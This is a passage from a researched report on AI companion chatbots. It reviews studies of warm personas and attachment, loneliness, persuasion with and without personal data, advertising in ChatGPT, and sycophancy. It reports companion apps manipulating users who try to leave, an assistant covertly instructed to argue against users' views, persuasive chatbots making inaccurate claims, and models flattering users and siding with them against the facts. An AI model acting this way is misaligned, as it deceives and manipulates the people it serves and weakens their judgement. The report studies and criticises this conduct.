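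As their one behavioural measure, the researchers let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The rate was highest for a moderately warm version but did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions overall.

Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and was lower at the warmest setting. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model was as warm as their own model at λ = 0.28. Ordinary assistants may therefore be fairly close to the level that produces the most attachment, whether or not their makers intended this. Increasing warmth also made the model agree with users more, so some of the effect on attachment may have come from flattery.

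| Outcome after a month | Warm versus cold personality | Emotional versus political topics | Memory versus no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was (0–100) | +7.4 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 | +2.1 | No detectable effect |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool (0–100) | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| How conscious AI seemed (0–100) | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |
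| Emotional health (standard deviations) | No detectable effect | −0.06 | No detectable effect |

Kirk and colleagues report that memory improved some measures of the relationship but mostly made no detectable difference. This is surprising, because participants clearly noticed the memory. Those who had it rated how far the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations at an average of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those without it. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher for remembering them, so a warm manner seems to make people feel known even when the system has kept nothing about them.

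### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people use chatbots?

Heavy chatbot users are often lonelier than light users, but this alone doesn't show that chatbots cause loneliness. Lonely people may use chatbots more, or a divorce or a lost job may increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of a 28-day ChatGPT trial with 981 adults. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which covered craving the chatbot and being distressed without it. The trial also recorded how participants' preferences for human and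 AI listeners changed.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores. The differences were small. One standard deviation more daily use was associated with about 0.10 points more emotional dependence on a five-point scale and 0.03 points more loneliness on a four-point scale. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so these are correlations.

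The randomised comparisons were less worrying. Both voices led to slightly less emotional dependence than text, by 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the expressive one. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also slightly less dependent. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional conversations increased reliance. The two trials measured different things. The first compared personal conversations with freely chosen topics, while Kirk and colleagues compared them with debates about policy.

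Fang and colleagues adjusted these comparisons for the time people spent talking, but the assigned version affected that time, which makes the comparisons harder to interpret. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people with text for 4.4. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. By the end, participants as a whole were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

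Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, in more than three million conversations from ordinary use. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most people almost never showed most of these cues. But for a small number, a given cue appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users could easily miss this small group.

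The same researchers used the trial to examine the link in both directions. People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more tended to socialise less by the end (−0.22). The second correlation is stronger but accounts for less than 5% of the variation between people.

Following people for longer can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to come first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly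 predict feeling less connected. The answer therefore depends partly on how loneliness is measured. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

Character.AI is closer to the products that worry regulators, since its users talk to personas. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 of its users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship at the second survey. Those who were more engaged at the second survey also spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing.

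The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company, and the pattern fits. But their measures of later chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing all came from the same survey, so they can't show which changed first. Someone who turned to a chatbot after falling out with his friends would also report more chatbot use and less company. The estimated effect on wellbeing through reduced contact was small, at about 0.02 standard deviations.

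The same laboratory's earlier study of Character.AI users suggests that people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions may be most at risk. These users had lower wellbeing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). They are also the people most likely to have been unhappy before they installed the app, so the companion may not have caused their lower wellbeing.

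### What happened when people stopped

Another way to address the problem is to take chatbots away from existing users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the others for one day. Software blocked more than thirty popular assistants.

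Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th to the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also met more people face to face and felt better supported, but their mood and general psychological wellbeing did not detectably improve. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16.

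These participants weren't using ChatGPT as a companion. More than 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the two weeks they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Asking a colleague how to word an email can lead to a conversation about something else, and people who ask ChatGPT instead may miss that conversation without noticing.

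The benefit was larger for people who had held an account longer, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may have become more embedded in the routines of long-term users.

This is stronger evidence of displacement than the surveys provide, because the researchers chose at random who would stop using AI, but it isn't evidence of dependency. The researchers accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone who would have found it very hard. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those told to give up AI for two weeks may have made more effort to see friends.

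### The evidence that companions help

Julian De Freitas, who studied the grief that followed Replika's update, has also produced some of the best-known evidence in favour of AI companions. In experiments he ran with colleagues, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, at least temporarily. According to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the relief was greater than from watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as great as from talking to a human stranger. De Freitas and colleagues also found that AI companions relieved loneliness over a week of use.

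They attribute the effect to "feeling heard", the sense that someone has paid attention and understood. The comparison with the task-based assistant supports this, because that assistant could answer messages too. The relief therefore seems to come from the companion's caring manner, which also increased attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. If a company made its chatbot colder to prevent attachment, the chatbot might also comfort lonely people less.

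However, a stranger is quite a low standard for comparison. The review also describes a study in which participants who texted a randomly assigned human peer every day became less lonely than those who texted an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly in person first, which may have given them an advantage. In a six-week study, college students assigned a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who did not receive the app. This suggests that a companion designed to improve wellbeing can do so, but it is weak evidence about apps that earn money from longer use.

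*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people assigned a companion chatbot with a control group and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it influenced their social lives more. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the cold ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month.

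People can also feel close to an AI very quickly. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in text conversations based on a procedure for helping strangers become close. In emotionally engaging conversations, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. Replika's users know they are talking to software, so this advantage may not carry over to them.

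These findings are compatible with the evidence of attachment and displacement, because a companion chatbot can make someone less lonely on a given evening and still, over several months, leave them spending less time with other people. Nobody has yet run a trial long enough to find out how often both happen to the same person.

### What the full-compliance test can rely on

The full-compliance test needs evidence that a chatbot can make someone like Tomas dependent without misusing personal data, and ideally without storing any.

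| Research | Feature or use linked to the result | Did the result need stored personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm, relationship-seeking personality (randomised) | Apparently not, since half the participants had a chatbot without memory, and memory itself mostly made little difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice and topic (randomised); time spent (observed) | Unknown, because ChatGPT's memory was on for everyone |
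| Phang and colleagues | Heavy use (observed) | Unknown, because the analysis did not isolate memory |
| Folk and Dunn | Social use of chatbots (observed) | Unknown, because the surveys did not compare chatbots with and without memory |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sustained use of Character.AI (observed) | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Zhao and colleagues | Access to AI assistants (randomised) | Not tested, though most use was for practical tasks |
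| De Freitas and colleagues | A caring manner that made people feel heard (randomised) | Probably not for the immediate relief, which did not depend on a long shared history |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Emotionally engaging conversation, with the AI labelled as human (randomised) | Probably not, since the procedure was designed for strangers |

The test's findings on attachment are well supported. Even if Hearth had deleted its list of facts about Tomas every night, a warm persona would probably still have made him sadder to leave and keener to come back. A rule that limited Hearth to storing the minimum data would therefore leave much of the cause of his attachment in place.

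Memory may still matter more for Tomas than it did in the trial. The participants' chatbots could draw on summaries of about twenty short conversations, whereas Nell could draw on six months of what Tomas had confided. He might find it harder to lose a companion that remembers his divorce and his quarrel with his brother than one that only seems to know him. No trial has compared chatbots with and without memory for that long.

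A warm persona also affects data protection indirectly. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants felt slightly more comfortable (2.5 points) sharing personal thoughts with the warm versions, and considerably more comfortable when the topics were emotional. Hearth could obtain valid consent for everything Tomas wrote about his health while Nell's manner encouraged him to write more.

The evidence doesn't yet support the worst parts of his story, such as his isolation and the three hours a night. The heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial averaged less than half an hour a day, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers assign lonely people to spend three hours with a clinging persona. Surveys and platform data include very heavy users, but can't show that the chatbot caused their isolation. A chatbot could therefore plausibly make people dependent while complying fully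 with data rules. The trials have identified a likely first step towards dependency, but no experiment has demonstrated the whole process.

A regulator might not need to wait for that. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparison with a more responsibly designed companion, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues comes close to making that comparison. Participants found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones. The cold versions left their emotional and social health no worse after a month, and participants felt less distress at parting from them. The warm versions made conversation more enjoyable and left participants in a better mood afterwards, but both effects faded. The warm versions therefore seem a worse choice for a user who wants only useful advice, though the better mood may be worth having for someone who opens the app because he is lonely.

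The deactivation experiment raises a different problem for critics of data protection. If using a chatbot for ordinary tasks slightly reduces people's contact with one another, Hearth could remove both Nell's memory and her needy lines and still leave some users lonelier. Neither data-protection rules nor a ban on manipulative personas would prevent this.

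## How much of a chatbot's power to persuade comes from personal data?

A warm persona can probably make someone like Tomas attached without any stored data, but Hearth might still need to know a lot about him to change his mind. Advertisers and political campaigns have long assumed that messages tailored to the recipient are more persuasive, and many warnings about AI are based on the same idea. A chatbot that knows someone's age, politics and worries could choose the argument most likely to persuade them.

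Limits on personal data would make users harder to influence if chatbots rely on that data to persuade. But if a chatbot persuades mainly because of how its developers trained and instructed it, such limits would achieve little, because the same arguments would work on a user it knows nothing about.

### Debating GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers had 900 people debate a topic such as school uniforms in writing for ten minutes, and randomly assigned each person a side and an opponent. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Half of the opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use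 these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers then compared the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent, using debates between two humans without personal information as the baseline. With the six facts, GPT-4 raised those odds by 81.2%. Without them it raised the odds by 21.9%, and human opponents who had the facts lowered them by 15.7%, but neither of these two results differed reliably from the baseline. The 81.2% increase gives odds of 1.812 to 1, which means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812).

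The important comparison for data protection is between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so the facts seemed to raise the odds by 48.7%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as statistically significant (*P* = 0.04), but their *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error and changed the *P* value to 0.07. The plausible range runs from a 2.9% reduction in the odds to a 127.6% increase. They now write that they can't conclusively establish from this comparison that the facts gave GPT-4 an extra advantage.

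The experiment therefore still shows that GPT-4 with personal information argued better than people did, but it does not show that the information was the reason. With only 50 debates in each of its twelve conditions, the experiment was too small to determine that.

### Personalisation against training and prompting

In a much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared personalisation with other ways of making a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

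The experiments tested three kinds of personalisation. The simplest added the person's initial opinion, and their reasons for it, to the model's instructions. Another trained the model on conversations labelled with people's opinions and nine demographic and political details. In the third, a second model used all this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

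| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion (points out of 100) | Does it need information about the person in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 | Yes |
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 | No |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 | No |
| Selecting the most persuasive of several draft replies (open-source models) | 2.32 | No |
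| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.50 | No |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 | No, though the chatbot reads what the person writes |

Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a program that scores draft replies by how far each is likely to shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts and sent the one with the highest score. The method made a small open-source model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped models from the leading companies much less, adding about 0.6 points.

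Data-protection law partly covers this method, because the reward model learns from what real people wrote. A company that trained one on its users' chats would need a lawful basis. But it could train on the chats of users who agreed and then use the result on everyone. Tomas refused to let Hearth train on his conversations, but that wouldn't protect him from a model that had learned to persuade from other customers' chats.

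The persuasive models all supplied a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructions based on psychological theories, such as appealing to the person's moral values, worked less well, and some did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The models' claims also tended to become less accurate as they made more of them. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive, since telling a model to invent information made it no more convincing. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

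A chatbot can also produce facts faster than a person can type. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments that matched people with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders could not paste text or type while they waited for a reply, so speed may have contributed to the AI's advantage.

### Trials with voters

In trials published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates in a real election (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). According to Nature Asia, the participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

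The Polish trial gives the most direct evidence about personal data, because one version of the chatbot did not personalise its arguments. More than 2,100 voters took part, according to Polskie Radio. People who talked to the standard chatbot for Rafał Trzaskowski were 9.5 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people whose chatbot supported his rival, Karol Nawrocki. Removing personalisation made no detectable difference, but neither did telling the chatbot to avoid facts, so the groups may have been too small to reveal moderate differences.

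In Canada, facts clearly made the chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre more persuasive. The standard version raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 9.8 points, and a version that avoided facts and evidence raised it by 6.9 points less. The experiment showed no such difference for his opponent, Mark Carney.

One Polish result does support personalisation. Among people who already supported Trzaskowski, the standard chatbot increased their stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, but the gain disappeared without personalisation. The gain also shrank when the chatbot was not specific, and Nawrocki's supporters showed no comparable gain. This is one result among many comparisons, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

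### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. People can call a message persuasive without changing their minds, so *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and actual persuasion as separate outcomes. It describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on whether they donated. Studies that ask people to rate a message may therefore make tailoring look more useful than studies that measure opinions or behaviour. Differences in measurement can't explain all of the disagreement, because some experiments have found that personalised messages also increase people's willingness to pay or donate.

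The quality of the untailored message matters too. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and a language model can already write a good generic message. In the debates by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences per stage. A debater who can make only one point gains more from knowing which point to choose than a chatbot that can make 25. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would fit both sets of results.

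*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared generic donation appeals with personalised ones and with appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person. Correct personalisation raised donations in only one of the two studies, but mismatched appeals did worse than generic ones in both. A company with outdated information about a user might therefore do better to use none. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so complying with it can also improve their tailoring.

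Finally, even an untailored chatbot receives personal information during the conversation. In most of these experiments it processed everything the participant wrote, so a woman who said she opposed a new tax because of her small shop had given it the most useful fact about her. The experiments measure only the effect of providing extra information beforehand. What participants disclose during the conversation may be one reason that effect is small, and it also limits what data minimisation could achieve.

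### Memory and repeated conversations

Most of these studies involved a single conversation, whereas companion chatbots can learn about their users over months. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, a second group's received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life and personality, and a third group's started afresh each day.

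Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot over the week, found it more competent and said they were more willing to act on its advice. Neither the memory nor the survey profile made people feel closer to it or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a final test. Repeated contact seems to have mattered more than the chatbot's access to personal data, although the study had no group without a chatbot to compare against.

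After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to follow its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have seemed presumptuous for knowing so much so soon. This can't fully explain the result, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that the extra instructions in both personalised versions may have changed the advice itself.

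People whose chatbot remembered them increased their disclosures faster than the others did, though their own ratings of how much they had disclosed did not differ. They also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in the final test. Both findings come from exploratory analyses, so they are less certain than the main results. If they hold up, a chatbot's memory may have more effect on how much personal data people disclose than on what they think.

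In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a longer relationship between users and a chatbot. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. They asked participants who already used AI to bring a document from their usual assistant describing their preferences, and everyone used the new assistant for four weeks before the experiment began. They then secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

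After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, roughly enough to take someone from the 50th to the 51st percentile. A single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or from the 50th to the 64th percentile. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the first effect would equal a shift of 1 percentage point and the second a shift of 21.

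The secret campaign had few chances to persuade anyone. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it came up, the assistant wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open argument. Among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

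Velez and colleagues did not compare assistants with and without personal information, so they can't say how much that information contributed. But familiarity and background knowledge evidently didn't make up for the lack of a sustained argument. Participants also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

The result is reassuring about elections, at least where a company only changes an assistant's instructions and doesn't retrain it. It is less reassuring about companion apps, because basic income rarely comes up in daily life, while a company that wants a user to stay online can have the app try to persuade him each time he says goodnight.

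### What happens when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues examined the moment when a user says goodbye to a chatbot. In records from three chatbots, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations. A goodbye, unlike closing a browser tab, signals to the software that the user is about to leave.

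The researchers tested six popular companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. 200 times on each app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and sold no paid extras, had no manipulative replies.

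The researchers used a new account or a fresh chat for each conversation, so that the app could not draw on an earlier one. The companions had therefore received only four messages, and because another language model wrote them, there was no real user to profile.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six fixed replies, modelled on those from the apps, and could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 Americans read similar exchanges and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

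| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed afterwards | Inclination to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role play, and refusing to let go | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
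| Plea not to be left alone | 42 seconds | 70 |

The hint, which plays on the fear of missing out, kept people in the conversation about six times as long as the neutral farewell. They sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral farewell. Curiosity explained much of this effect. Expected enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. Some of the other replies made people angry, and anger led them to write more without staying longer, often to tell the chatbot off.

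The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept chatting after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely. When Jessie's replies expressed a fear of being left alone again, one participant answered, "You have been more than enough." These people knew they were talking to software and wanted to leave, but still followed the manners they would use with a person.

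Guilt did not explain why people stayed, even when the message seemed designed to provoke it. The researchers had expected that guilt might require an established relationship, and no participant had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes. Someone like Tomas, who apologised to Nell after six months of nightly conversations, might respond differently.

Another experiment with 1,160 Americans varied how long people talked to the companion before saying goodbye. The hint worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen. Participants who received it were much more curious than those who received a neutral farewell, but did not expect to enjoy continuing any more.

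These tactics count as manipulation, and they don't require a profile of the user, since the experiment used the same sentences for everyone. Hearth could have its persona hint at a secret whenever any customer tried to log off.

An extra minute and a half is a small harm by itself, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of repeating it every evening for a year. The audit also reflects how the apps behaved in 2025. But it does show that a company can build a companion that lets people leave, as Flourish did. Market pressure may not be enough to make others follow, because the most effective tactic, the hint, was also among the least likely to drive users away. People recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral reply but were no more inclined to quit the app.

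### Advertising in ChatGPT

Besides encouraging people to keep talking to it, a chatbot can also sell them things. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put ads in ChatGPT and launched them in February, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* says the ads run in 89 countries, while The Information puts the number at 83. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

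*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers. For example, someone who asks how to end a tenancy and then how many boxes a two-room flat needs is probably about to hire a van. The system can work this out from the current conversation, without knowing the person's age, income or browsing history.

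Data-protection law still applies to this step, because OpenAI needs a lawful basis for using the messages to choose advertisements. A user who could refuse that use would see less relevant ads. The law offers less protection when the advertisement is itself a conversation. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", which the company began testing in September 2026. Users who click on an advertisement can start a conversation with a business-sponsored agent.

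The political experiments suggest that such an agent might persuade the customer by giving many facts about the van, some of which might be wrong. This tactic would work on nearly anyone. If the findings carry over from politics to shopping, the business would gain more from good instructions for the agent than from a profile of the customer. The findings may not carry over, since people often have firmer opinions about immigration than about vans, and a seller can offer a discount.

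A lack of chances to raise the subject weakened the secret campaign for or against basic income. A sponsored agent would not face that problem either, because the customer has clicked on the advertisement and raised the subject himself. OpenAI makes a similar point to advertisers when it describes ChatGPT as a place "where decisions take shape".

There is little public evidence yet on how strongly chatbot advertising influences people. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, describes an experiment in which language models drew personal information out of users and then worked sponsored content into their replies. 13% more participants said the model had influenced them than with a version without advertisements. The experiment combined personalisation with advertising, so it can't show which was responsible. The result also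 relies on what participants reported, and people may not notice when an advertisement has influenced them. OpenAI will probably learn more before outside researchers do. In *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), it announced more tools for measuring what the ads achieve.

### Where personal data still matters

Personalisation experiments mostly test what a chatbot should say to someone already in the conversation. They don't test how a company chooses whom to approach, though a profile could be much more useful for that.

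In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points overall and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. In the American election trial, the pro-Trump chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.0 points among Trump supporters who weren't certain to vote, but by only 0.8 points among those who were. A campaign that knew who disagreed with it, or which of its supporters might not vote, could target those people and get a much larger effect from the same chatbot.

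Personal data can also help a company choose when to try to persuade someone. The software can detect a goodbye from the conversation, but the company needs records to tell that a user has been awake past midnight three nights running, or that his subscription ends tomorrow. *Sensed but Not Told* concerns a more intrusive method, in which a chatbot adapts to people's bodily signals without telling them. Such measurements could count as health data, in which case the usual rules on notice and explicit consent would address the problem quite directly.

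Limits on data therefore make it harder to find susceptible people and to reach them at a bad moment. This protects people more when each approach costs money, as it does for a campaign that pays canvassers, than when an app can contact all its customers for almost nothing. Hearth doesn't need to work out which customers are lonely, because it sends everyone the same message at nine o'clock, and people like Tomas identify themselves by answering.

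## How can a chatbot weaken a person's own judgement?

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued for a policy or a candidate, but a companion chatbot can also affect someone's judgement simply by agreeing with him. In the invented example, Nell's replies supported Tomas's side of a quarrel with his brother, and Tomas decided not to ring him. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users, flatter them or take their side more than the facts warrant.

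A chatbot may weaken a person's judgement by agreeing with them. Developers train chatbots on human approval, and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. This agreement may make users more confident in what they already thought. Because it is also pleasant, they may come back for more and have less reason to consult anyone who might tell them they are wrong.

### How approval turns into agreement

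A language model first learns from a vast amount of text, and developers then adjust it using people's reactions to its replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe a common method, in which developers train a preference model. Like the reward model in the persuasion experiments, it scores replies, but by how likely people are to prefer them. If two replies have the scores *a* and *b*, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is:

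*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two replies 60% of the time. A preference model trained on these choices will score that reply about 0.4 points higher. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. If the two replies were otherwise equal, a chatbot trained hard enough would give the agreeable one almost every time, even though people only mildly preferred it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites evidence that people's choices can favour agreeable replies that are no more truthful.

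As with training for persuasion, Hearth could instil this habit using other people's ratings and none of Tomas's data.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

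Newer models do not seem to be becoming more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it has not disappeared.

### What agreement does in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute from the Reddit forum, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own past.

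| Experiment | Feeling in the right, after approval compared with disapproval | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply supposedly from a human or from an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to put things right or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, in which 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

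People also rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions. A warm style did not change the effect on people's judgement. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A cold chatbot that approved of everything could therefore still make people surer of themselves, even though attachment seems to depend on a warm manner.

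These experiments probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because they compared approval with outright disapproval. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told the comparison chatbot to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from people backing down under criticism. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

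Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which set out several perspectives without taking sides, in an experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants no more likely to blame the other person than a neutral conversation did, and no less willing to consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues measured somewhat different things, but the difference between the two studies' findings suggests that disapproval accounted for part of Cheng and colleagues' result.

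### Do users see through it?

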